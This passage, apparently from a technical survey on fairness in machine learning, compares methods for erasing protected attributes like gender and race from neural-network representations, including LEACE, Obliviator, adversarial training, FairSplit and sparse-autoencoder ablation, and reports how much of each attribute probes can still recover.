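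The Obliviator team tested leakage with ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. On Bias in Bios and two DIAL tasks, that accuracy was 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier erasure method and close to chance after Obliviator. In another check, the team erased the attribute with a single large network. Neural-network probes then scored at chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80%. The neural-network probes reached similar accuracy once the team reduced the number of dimensions, so the attribute had still been present and the probes had failed to learn it. For the same reason, leakage figures from papers that use different probes are not directly comparable.

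Akbari and colleagues also varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment in DIAL. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, β is 0.6. The table gives sentiment accuracy (%) at three levels of erasure when the erasure does not use sentiment labels.

| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
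|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Race accuracy brought down to 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Race accuracy brought down to 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Near-complete erasure lowered sentiment performance by less than one point in the balanced data and by almost 15 points in the most skewed. Akbari and colleagues explain the larger drop by the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of how dialect and the representation depend on each other. The limits for correlated labels may also explain it, since making the representation independent of dialect in the skewed sample removes part of the sentiment signal.

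### A decoder that is given the attribute

Obliviator preserves information by keeping HSIC with h high. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object that a high HSIC depends on the chosen functions and need not mean that r retains much information. They use an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns h into r, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from r together with the true value of Z. The training loss is

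average of |h − d(r, Z)|² + λ · HSIC(r, Z).

Because the decoder receives Z separately, r doesn't have to carry it. Anything else that r drops makes the reconstruction worse.

Their main theorem assumes that h is a one-to-one function of Z and some remaining content U, and that U is independent of Z. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect and r is independent of Z. Then

I(h; r) = I(h, Z; r) = I(Z; r) + I(h; r | Z) = 0 + H(h | Z).

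The first step holds because h determines Z, and the last holds because r and Z together determine h. Any erased representation can keep at most H(h | Z) under the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, so r loses nothing beyond the attribute.

The theorem requires U and Z to be independent, which is a strong assumption. If U includes a profession that is more common among women, U and Z are dependent and the theorem does not apply. Real training also achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor perfect independence. Simai and colleagues varied the dependence in a simulation and found that small violations caused small losses.

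One study compared its own eraser with Obliviator on Bias in Bios, at similar levels of leakage, using frozen representations from four language models. The study's eraser used no profession labels. The ranges for Obliviator cover its unsupervised and supervised versions, and all figures are approximate.

| Language model | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy, Obliviator (%) | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder (%) |
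|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |

On BERT, the autoencoder beat supervised Obliviator by 13 points. On DIAL, it matched supervised Obliviator at detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, and beat it on sentiment when leakage was low. The erasers therefore caused much of the loss in task performance in the earlier experiments, and the correlation between gender and profession did not make that loss unavoidable.

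### Erasure on more capable models

Akbari and colleagues report that erasing gender removes less information about profession from the representations of more capable models. GPT-2, which is about as complex as BERT, showed a similar trade-off to BERT. LLaMA and DeepSeek showed better ones, and with profession labels, fully erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations caused only a mild loss of profession information. They conclude that LLaMA and DeepSeek separate gender from profession better, and that the loss depends more on what a particular model has learned than on a fixed link between gender and profession in the world.

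The later figures support this only in part. At nearly the same leakage, the upper end of Obliviator's range rises from 61% on BERT to 70% on DeepSeek, but the lower end falls from 56% to 50%. The conditional autoencoder gains about two points. The LLaMA row isn't fairly comparable because its gender accuracy is higher.

Representation size is also a confounder. The LLaMA and DeepSeek representations have 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2, and a larger space leaves more room to keep features apart. Akbari and colleagues suggest that erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less in LLaMA and DeepSeek because their representations are "better disentangled", but they did not measure the angle between gender and profession directions in any of the models, so this explanation has no separate support.

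### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

None of these benchmarks reports leakage among people with the same task label. He et al. designed their experiments to measure it. They fitted each eraser on one set of people, trained the probes for Z on a second set and tested on a third. They gave some of these probes the true label Y as an additional input and scored those probes only on pairs of people with the same Y. They fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before the main experiment.

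The experiments on photographs used CelebA, in which each face has 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". One label served as the task and another as the attribute. Of the 100 pairs chosen in advance, 85 had enough images in all four combinations of the two labels to be used. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.68 and was largest for smiling and high cheekbones. The four networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) had been trained on general images in different ways.

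After LEACE, the average AUROC for Z among people with the same label was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the network, so 91 to 97% of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of what remained was non-linear, but a linear part also remained and grew with the correlation, as the incompatibility theorem predicts. For CLIP, a linear probe with access to the label scored 0.58 on average and 0.62 in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations.

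The loss of task performance was small on average and affected mostly linear predictors. Between 76% and 80% of it came from pairs of images that differed in the attribute as well as the label. In the most correlated third, this part of the loss was 0.031 to 0.039 in AUROC for linear predictors and at most 0.003 for small neural networks. Using only measurements taken before erasure, the normal-distribution formula from the earlier section predicted the loss for linear predictors to within about 0.003 on average and explained 92 to 96% of the variation between pairs, so an organisation could estimate this loss before erasing anything.

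The task-conditional variant of LEACE removes the differences between attribute groups within each label but keeps the difference explained by the label. It removed about two thirds of this loss in the most correlated third of the 85 pairs and made almost no difference in the middle third. In the least correlated third it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all pairs, the improvement was not significant in the planned test after correction for multiple tests. Leakage within labels was slightly lower than with LEACE but still high, since neither method limits what non-linear predictors can recover.

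### Chest tubes again

The chest X-rays, where β is 0.77, are a much harder case. He and colleagues used three networks: RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions, and the general-purpose DINOv2. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO. Except in the third row, the tube results come from whichever probe did better, a linear one or a small neural network.

| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
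|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a probe can still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE would nevertheless pass two common audits, because a linear probe scores 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, and the best probe on new patients scores 0.804, below the 0.89 that the diagnosis alone would give.

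Erasure lowered the linear pneumothorax predictor's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from pairs in which one patient had a tube and the other did not. After erasure, the predictor distinguished patients with untreated pneumothoraces from healthy patients without a tube with an AUROC of 0.81, but managed only 0.61 for treated patients, close to the 0.62 from the idealised calculation in the earlier section. Before erasure, treated cases had been easier to detect than untreated ones, with an AUROC of 0.95. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the representation, in a form that linear predictors could not use.

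Task-conditional LEACE cut the linear loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Some of that gain could come from letting the predictor use the tube as a shortcut again, but performance also rose from 0.808 to 0.854 among patients without a tube. On the other two networks, task-conditional LEACE cut the linear loss by about three quarters.

In exchange, task-conditional LEACE no longer protects the attribute across the whole population. Someone with only the erased representation can identify the tube with an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.804 after LEACE, so task-conditional LEACE would look leakier in an audit that pools all patients. It also needs enough patients in every combination of label and attribute. Only about 100 images per fitting set showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and among images without a pneumothorax, the linear probe identified the tube better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651)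 than after LEACE (0.608). When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released, the linear probe fell to about chance within both diagnoses with task-conditional LEACE, but not with LEACE. The neural network still reached 0.655.

### An eraser that added information

He and colleagues also tested post-hoc orthogonalization, which other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray representations. This method fits a regression of h on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part from each image's h. When tube and diagnosis were strongly correlated, orthogonalization made the leak worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC of a neural-network probe for the tube rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on RAD-DINO, from 0.81 to 0.88 on DINOv2 and from 0.80 to 0.95 on BiomedCLIP.

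Orthogonalization subtracts the difference between the average image with a tube and the average image without one. Because most images with a tube also show a pneumothorax, this moves every tube image away from the pneumothorax side, whatever its diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shift then shows which ones have a tube. Orthogonalization can add information about Z in this way because it uses each patient's true Z, whereas LEACE cannot because it computes its edit from h alone.

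### From available information to the network's own computation

Each of these scores depends on a newly trained predictor, so it measures what someone could learn from one layer's output. A hospital that shares representations needs to know this, but the scores are less informative about how the network stores or uses the attribute. Erasing Z can leave predictions of Y almost as accurate even when every neuron mixes the two, as in the earlier example with Y + Z and Y − Z. A small loss in accuracy therefore does not show that the network keeps Y and Z in separate places.

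The network's own readout can also respond to erasure differently from a retrained one. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and left the readout frozen, so their theorem about identical predictions did not apply. They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" after a profession depended on two scores, one for stereotype ("plumber") and one for the word's actual gender ("waitress"). A one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 before erasure and by about 0.8 after either LEACE or SPLINCE. For actual gender, the factor was 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. Although the two erasers collapse the same line, LEACE weakened the model's use of legitimate gender information and SPLINCE strengthened it.

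A linear edit is simplest at the last layer, because only a linear readout follows. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers and that preserving the task covariance can require large distortions of h. The layers that follow a middle layer are also non-linear, so they could recover the attribute after a linear edit, as He and colleagues' neural-network probes did.

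## Experiments that train a network to keep the two apart

An eraser works with whatever arrangement of features training produced. Researchers can instead train the encoder (the layers that compute h) to leave the attribute out of h or to store it in a part of h that the classifier doesn't receive.

### Training against an adversary

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) is an early application of adversarial training to fairness. Three networks train together. The encoder computes h, a classifier predicts Y from h, and an adversary predicts Z from h. The adversary's training lowers its own loss, while the encoder and the classifier minimise

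task loss − λ · adversary's loss.

The encoder's loss falls when the adversary does worse at predicting the protected attribute from the hidden representation h. In practice, a gradient reversal layer often sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes h to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on the way back, so the encoder's weights move in the opposite direction from the one that would help the adversary.

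If the losses are cross-entropies, the best possible adversary has a loss of H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains given h. Against that adversary, the encoder minimises the task loss plus λ · I(h; Z), up to a constant, so any information about Z in h raises the encoder's loss. *FairITR* (2026), which uses adversarial training to learn rules for choosing treatments, proves that the decisions are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum. A real adversary does worse than the best possible one, so the encoder can also lower its loss by keeping information about Z in a form that the adversary fails to find.

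### A fresh attacker

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured how much such an adversary misses. The encoder converts each word of a tweet to a vector and passes the vectors in order through a recurrent network, which outputs h. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative and whether it mentions another user. The protected attributes were the author's race (again inferred from dialect), gender and age group. The data were balanced, so β was zero and guessing gave 50% accuracy.

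After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary predicted race from the sentiment encoder with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture, the attacker, on the same tweets. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table gives the attacker's accuracy (%) in all four settings; the adversary's was around 50% in each.

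| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race signal from the sentiment encoder but very little of the gender and age signals. Attackers also reached 58.1 to 64.3% accuracy on the encoders' own training tweets, so overfitting does not explain the remaining signal. A likelier reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Rare words may also contribute, because training updates their vectors less often. Tweets whose race label nearly every attacker predicted correctly contained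 rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed.

Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. For race and sentiment, neither a larger adversary nor a larger λ brought the attacker's accuracy below 56.0%. Using five adversaries at once lowered it to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also built an unbalanced version of the data, in which race and sentiment were correlated, and tested the attacker on balanced tweets so that guessing race from sentiment would not raise its accuracy. The attacker reached 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Making the adversary larger increased the leak, with attacker accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

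More recent work is consistent with these findings. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a simple logistic probe still recovered considerable attribute information after adversarial training, though usually less as the adversary's weight increased. A survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), says the method can be unstable and often removes the information only partly.

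An adversary can fail to predict a protected attribute even as the groups become easier to tell apart in the hidden layer. In *Ethical Adversaries* (2020), an adversary trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Yet plots of the last hidden layer showed the racial groups more clearly separated than in a network trained without an adversary.

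### Equal outcomes by recognising the group

Another approach penalises unequal outputs and leaves h unconstrained. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, added this term to the training loss:

λ · (average output for Z = 1 − average output for Z = 0)².

They used each of nine CelebA facial attributes in turn as the task and as the protected attribute, which gives 72 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a standard image network at 12 values of λ, discarded networks that had collapsed to a nearly constant answer, and trained a linear probe for Z on each remaining network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe's accuracy tended to rise with λ, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was "attractive" and the attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. They saw similar trends with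 a smaller network, on a second set of faces, and when they edited the training labels towards parity instead of adding a penalty.

A parity penalty makes a good estimate of race useful to a network that receives only the image. Suppose an effusion detector flags 41% of White patients and 33% of Black patients, and training requires it to flag 37% of both. It can do so with little loss of accuracy by raising the threshold for White patients and lowering it for Black patients, because this changes only borderline decisions. Earlier work had proved that group-specific thresholds give the most accurate classifier at any permitted parity gap. To apply such thresholds, the network must first estimate the patient's race from the image.

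To test whether parity-trained networks behave this way, Lohaus and colleagues built one that does so openly. It has two readouts, or heads, on the same h. Head f predicts the task label, and head g predicts the attribute, with outputs mostly near 0 or 1. Their weighted sum is

F = f + a₁g + a₂,

where a₁ sets how far the threshold shifts between groups. Since both heads are linear in h, the sum is too:

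F = (w_f + a₁w_g)·h + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂).

The two heads thus merge into a single ordinary readout, and nothing in the finished architecture shows that it contains a group detector.

The test then had three steps:

1. Choose a₁ and a₂ so that F reproduces the decisions of a parity-trained network as closely as possible. For "attractive" and sex, F matched them about as well as a second parity-trained network with a different random start did.
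2. Go in the other direction, by subtracting a multiple of g from the parity-trained network's score. This recovered the decisions of a network trained without any fairness penalty, again about as well as retraining did.
3. In the imitation F, replace each person's g with the typical value for the other sex and count the decisions that change. For the networks closest to parity, about 30% changed, compared with about 7% from retraining with a new random start.

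The third step changes the imitation rather than the parity-trained network, so it gives evidence about how that network behaves but not about which directions in h it uses. The result also depends on the task. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the parity gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and Lohaus and colleagues could not tell whether the network was treating the sexes differently.

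Where the test is positive, the network has separated the groups in h and uses that separation to treat them differently. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks that do this are likely to be unlawful in many settings. US law bans different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even as affirmative action. They also cite the opposing view that designing an algorithm to be non-discriminatory from the start is legally safer than adjusting its scores afterwards.

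Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found a similar pattern in a bias unrelated to demographics. Language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often rely on how many words the two share. Training against this shortcut raised accuracy on counterexamples from 38.9% to as much as 75.3%. It also raised the accuracy of a linear probe for word overlap from 88.8% to 93.6%, possibly because a model needs to represent a shortcut to correct for it.

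### FairSplit

In October 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues proposed FairSplit, which divides h into two parts. A mask b assigns each of the m entries of h the value 1 or 0. Entries with a 1 form the Fair Space, the only part the classifier receives. Entries with a 0 form the Sensitive Space, which is meant to absorb information about the attribute Z.

**The assignment rule.** For each entry, let V_Y be its spread within task classes, meaning the sum of squared distances between each example's value and the average for its class. Let V_Z be its spread within protected groups, computed in the same way. The rule first allows b to take any value from 0 to 1 and minimises

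b²V_Y + (1 − b)²V_Z.

Setting the slope, 2bV_Y − 2(1 − b)V_Z, to zero gives

b = V_Z / (V_Y + V_Z).

FairSplit smooths this value over successive batches of data and rounds it to 0 or 1.

If an entry has V_Y = 2 and V_Z = 6 (invented numbers), its values vary less within each task class than within each group. The rule gives b = 6/8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, so the entry joins the Fair Space. If the two numbers were swapped, b would be 0.25 and the entry would join the Sensitive Space.

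An entry can join the Fair Space and still reveal the attribute, because the rule only requires it to separate the classes more than it separates the groups. Suppose its total spread is 10, also an invented number. The spread between classes is 10 − 2 = 8 and the spread between groups is 10 − 6 = 4, so the group explains 40% of the entry's variance. The rule is also applied to one entry at a time. If Y and Z are independent and balanced, an entry that holds Y + Z has the same spread within classes as within groups, and b is 0.5. No mask can separate Y from Z within that entry, so the encoder has to rearrange its features.

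**The training losses.** Three terms drive this rearrangement. One is the ordinary task loss, computed from the Fair Space alone. The second reduces the spread within classes in the Fair Space and within groups in the Sensitive Space. The third uses HSIC, the measure of dependence that Obliviator also uses:

ρ_f · HSIC(Fair Space, Z) − ρ_s · HSIC(Sensitive Space, Z).

Training penalises dependence on the protected attribute Z in the Fair Space and rewards it in the Sensitive Space. It alternates between updating the network with the mask fixed and updating the mask with the network fixed.

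**The bound on the parity gap.** With two groups and one linear score w·h on the Fair Space, the bound follows from the covariance formula used earlier for linear guardedness. If p is the share of people with Z = 1, the gap between the groups' average scores is

|w·Cov(h, Z)| / (p(1 − p)) ≤ B √d · |Cov(h, Z)| / (p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of entries in the Fair Space and B is the largest absolute weight in w. The inequality holds because a vector of d weights, none larger than B, has a length of at most B√d. Shkabrii and colleagues prove the general version for any number of classes and groups, with the covariance expressed as a linear form of HSIC.

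In trained networks, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap on Adult and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest group is 5% of the data. The bound applies to average scores, not decisions, and does not imply that a small h is fair in itself. When Shkabrii and colleagues shrank an ordinary network's representation on Adult to 32 entries, the parity gap in decisions stayed at about 20 points.

### What FairSplit achieved

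The table gives, in percent, average precision (how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones) and the parity gap in decisions. The task is to predict the "attractive" label in CelebA and income in Adult, and the protected attribute in both is sex. For every fairness method, Shkabrii and colleagues considered the settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's average precision and chose those with the smallest parity gap on validation data.

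| Training method | CelebA precision | CelebA parity gap | Adult precision | Adult parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 52.8 | 76.7 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial | 84.9 | 45.9 | 72.8 | 6.1 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 81.3 | 23.9 | 73.0 | 1.9 |
| FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 72.9 | 1.0 |

The split accounts for a modest part of the CelebA result. An HSIC penalty on all of h, with no mask, cut the gap to 26.6. Adding the mask lowered it to 22.2, and adding the losses on the Sensitive Space lowered it to 18.3. Precision was about the same in all three cases.

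The loss of precision depends on β, as the error-sum bound would suggest. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled CelebA to vary only the difference in smiling rates between the sexes. When the difference was 5 points, FairSplit lowered precision by 0.9 points and cut the parity gap from 4.0 to 0.7. When it was 45 points, FairSplit lowered precision by 6.7 points and still left a parity gap of 20.3.

The Fair Space looks worse when tested with probes. The table shows the probes' accuracy (%) in predicting Z, averaged over groups so that a large group doesn't dominate.

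| Data and attribute | Ordinary h, linear probe | Fair Space, linear probe | Fair Space, small neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 71.7 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 50 |
| CelebA, sex | 85.7 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 50 |
| UTKFace, race (three groups) | 69.4 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 33 |
| COMPAS, sex and age (four groups) | 45.1 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 25 |

On COMPAS, the Fair Space reduced the linear probe's accuracy to the level of guessing. On Adult, it lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 11 points but barely changed the neural network probe's accuracy, which was 79.1% on the ordinary h.

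On CelebA, even the linear probe predicted sex slightly better from the Fair Space than from an ordinary network's h, although the parity gap had fallen by almost two thirds. Lohaus and colleagues found the same combination in parity-trained networks, so FairSplit's classifier may partly be correcting for sex rather than ignoring it. Shkabrii and colleagues did not run a test that could distinguish the two. They state that FairSplit reduces the linear dependence on Z but does not remove Z entirely. Their adversarial baseline did worse on Adult, where a linear probe predicted sex from its h with 80.0% accuracy, higher than from the ordinary network's h.

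### Separate spaces for disease and demographics

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) applies a similar idea to CheXpert. One encoder feeds two small heads. The first produces a disease representation, trained to predict the diagnosis, and the second produces a demographic representation, trained to predict age, sex and ethnicity. The deployed model uses only the disease representation.

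Two penalties reduce the dependence between the demographic and disease representations. The first targets conditional leakage: it subtracts each diagnosis's average from both representations and penalises any remaining correlation between an entry of one and an entry of the other. The second compares distances between patients across the whole batch and penalises any tendency for patients who are far apart in the demographic representation to be far apart in the disease one too. It therefore also targets differences that the diagnosis explains, so the two penalties conflict when disease rates differ between groups.

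A third component pulls together the features of patients who have the same diagnosis but come from different groups. It uses three learned patterns per class and pulls hardest on patients whose images follow a similar pattern, to avoid erasing real differences in how a disease appears.

Sun and colleagues tested four diagnostic labels on 34,809 images, divided into eight groups by sex, age and ethnicity. The probes in the last two columns are small neural networks.

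| Method | Mean AUROC | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Sex accuracy (%) | Ethnicity accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.838 | 15.41 | 86.22 | 62.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.818 | 15.73 | 85.95 | 61.94 |
| Separate spaces | 0.834 | 10.86 | 82.50 | 59.35 |

The method cut the equalized-odds gap by almost a third for a small loss in AUROC. But a probe could still identify the patient's sex from the disease representation more than four times out of five. Its accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation across the four tasks. The similarity between the geometry of the disease representation and that of a model trained only on demographics fell by 59%, so the overall arrangement of patients can change a great deal with little effect on a probe's accuracy.

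Two heads alone did not separate the features. With only the heads and their labels, the equalized-odds gap was 16.67 points, worse than with ordinary training. Adding the two penalties reduced the gap to 14.28, while adding the cross-group alignment without the penalties raised it to 17.72. Using all the components together reduced it to 10.86.

### Is training more complete than erasure?

Erasure is more complete than training against linear probes. LEACE reduces every linear probe to a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE, while FairSplit left a linear probe at 88.2% on CelebA. *BLIND* (2022) describes adversarial training as too unstable to be practical and says later erasure methods handle leakage better. Both approaches usually leave a strong signal for non-linear probes, and the results closest to chance came from Obliviator, an eraser. But these studies used different networks,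 data and probes, and none compared FairSplit or the chest X-ray method with a modern eraser on the same task.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, explain theoretically why training leaves so much behind. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs and adds no noise, h determines the input, so it carries exactly as much information about Z as the input does, whatever the training loss. Training can make that information harder to read but cannot remove it. Cerrato and colleagues apply this to networks with unlimited numerical precision and smooth activation functions such as tanh. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU activations, coarse rounding, random noise, or weights that merge different inputs, which is how a projection such as LEACE can destroy information. They also trained eight methods on six datasets, about 225,000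 model fits in all, and used automated searches for the best probe. They concluded that methods without noise or rounding have serious problems removing sensitive information.

Training has an advantage over erasure because it can change which evidence the encoder extracts. In the small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, an unwanted feature largely disappeared from h when the encoder was free to train, but survived when only the decoder was. It is hard to tell from a model's decisions whether a training method has changed the encoder in this way. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes a language model whose gender bias in predicting occupations fell even though its internal layers were frozen, so the improvement did not come from a change in its representations. Among the debiasing methods tested, scrubbing the training text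 changed the representation, while the others mostly changed how the model used it. When the researchers retrained the debiased models on the original biased data, bias returned least in the model trained on scrubbed text. It was highest in the one trained on oversampled data, which had not been the most biased before retraining.

### What a split at the last layer leaves in earlier ones

Hiding Z in the last layer does not hide it in earlier ones, which may hold far more information about it.

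Elazar and Goldberg found some direct evidence that the recurrent network in their adversarially trained encoder was mainly responsible for hiding race, and that the word vectors feeding it still carried the attribute. They combined the word vectors from this encoder, which was trained with five adversaries, with the recurrent network from an ordinary encoder. An attacker predicted race from this hybrid with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 64.5% on the fully ordinary encoder. The opposite hybrid, with ordinary word vectors and the adversarially trained recurrent network, gave 59.3%. The parts came from separately trained models, but both hybrids still predicted sentiment about as well as the originals.

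FairSplit likewise leaves the attribute in the earlier layers. In one set of experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues froze the image network CLIP and trained only a small network on top of it. On four CelebA tasks, a linear probe predicted sex from the resulting Fair Space with 50 to 64% accuracy, although CLIP itself had not changed. Training a Sensitive Space also requires the earlier layers to supply the attribute. In the CelebA model in which they trained every layer, sex could be predicted with 94.8% accuracy from the two spaces together, compared with 85.7% from an ordinary network's h. The demographic head in the chest X-ray method also requires the encoder it shares with the disease head to supply demographic information.

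Lohaus and colleagues expected methods that conceal Z in the last layer to avoid group awareness there, but left open whether it persists in earlier layers. Neither Shkabrii and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues probed those earlier layers, so their results do not show whether Z and the task features are any less entangled in the middle of the network than before.

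## Interventions on neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features

Erasure and retraining change h as a whole. Researchers can also ablate a small part of one layer, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how the network's own output changes. The result depends heavily on the size of the part they ablate.

| Unit | What an edit removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | Everything in h along several directions, on every input | Task features that use any of those directions |
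| Direction | The part of h along one line, on every input | Task features at an angle to the line, and attribute information stored elsewhere |
| Neuron | One entry of h | Several features mixed in the same entry |
| Latent | One dictionary entry's contribution, only on inputs where it is active | Other latents that carry the same attribute |
| Group of latents | The contributions of all the chosen latents | Task information carried by some of them |

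### Neurons that mix gender and occupation

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small networks to classify biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Each network's last hidden layer had 30 neurons. Each neuron scanned the text for phrases of two, three or four words and kept its strongest match.

For every neuron, the team drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers judged whether the cloud suggested a surgeon, a nurse or either, and were told not to treat gender words as evidence. If the majority disagreed with the profession that the neuron's readout weight supported, the team disabled the neuron. They then retrained the readout on the remaining neurons.

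The intervention disabled an average of 11.3 of the 30 neurons. A measure of the difference in false-positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the matching measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But some of the remaining neurons responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". The workers had kept these neurons because the phrases concern an occupation. A readout can't use such a neuron's evidence about occupation without also using its evidence about gender.

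One annotator then disabled every neuron whose main phrases contained a gender word, whatever else they contained. The gaps narrowed further, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.950 to 0.933. The same approach reduced performance more in detecting abusive language, where neurons responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". Disabling the 12 neurons that the workers rejected increased gender bias. The stricter rule disabled 18 neurons and reduced the bias but lowered the F1 score by 4%.

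### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to rewrite h in units that each carry one concept. It expands h into a dictionary with many more entries than h has dimensions, and training keeps most entries at zero on any one input. The autoencoders in the earlier toy experiments instead compressed many features into a few dimensions.

The encoder computes the activations f of the latents, and the decoder rebuilds h from them:

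f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E), ĥ = W_D f + b_D.

Column i of W_D is the direction vᵢ that latent i adds to the rebuilt vector, in an amount fᵢ. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard training loss as

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. Every column of W_D must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making f any sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

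The loss does not include Y or Z. People interpret a latent after training by reading the texts that activate it and checking which output words become less likely when they ablate it.

Ablating latent i replaces h with h − fᵢvᵢ. This leaves h unchanged where fᵢ is zero, whereas projecting out a direction changes every h with a component along it. Ablating a latent can therefore make edits that no linear map can. In the smallest case of superposition described earlier, two features share one number, h = A − B. Suppose an SAE has one latent equal to ReLU(h), with decoder direction +1, and another equal to ReLU(−h), with direction −1. Ablating the second latent turns every negative h into 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. The readout for B is then always zero, and the readout for A stays the same on every input. This requires the SAE to have learned both latents, but a trained SAE may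 learn only one, as in the toy model with nearly opposite pairs.

### SHIFT on Bias in Bios

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents to remove gender from a profession classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. The classifier was a linear readout on the language model Pythia-70M, applied to the average of h over the words of a biography. They trained SAEs at three places in each layer, where h has 512 entries and the dictionary has 32,768.

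The training set contained only male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios biographies, so gender determined profession and β was 1. An eraser fitted to these biographies could not remove gender and keep profession, because the two labels were the same. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the latents that matter.** For each latent, estimate how much setting it to zero would change the classifier's loss. An exact answer needs a separate run per latent, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient of the loss at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value, and multiplied the average by the change in the latent. This left 67 latents with sizeable effects.
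2. **Judge them.** The researchers inspected each latent's strongest activations in general text. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. **Ablate the irrelevant latents** wherever they occur in the model.
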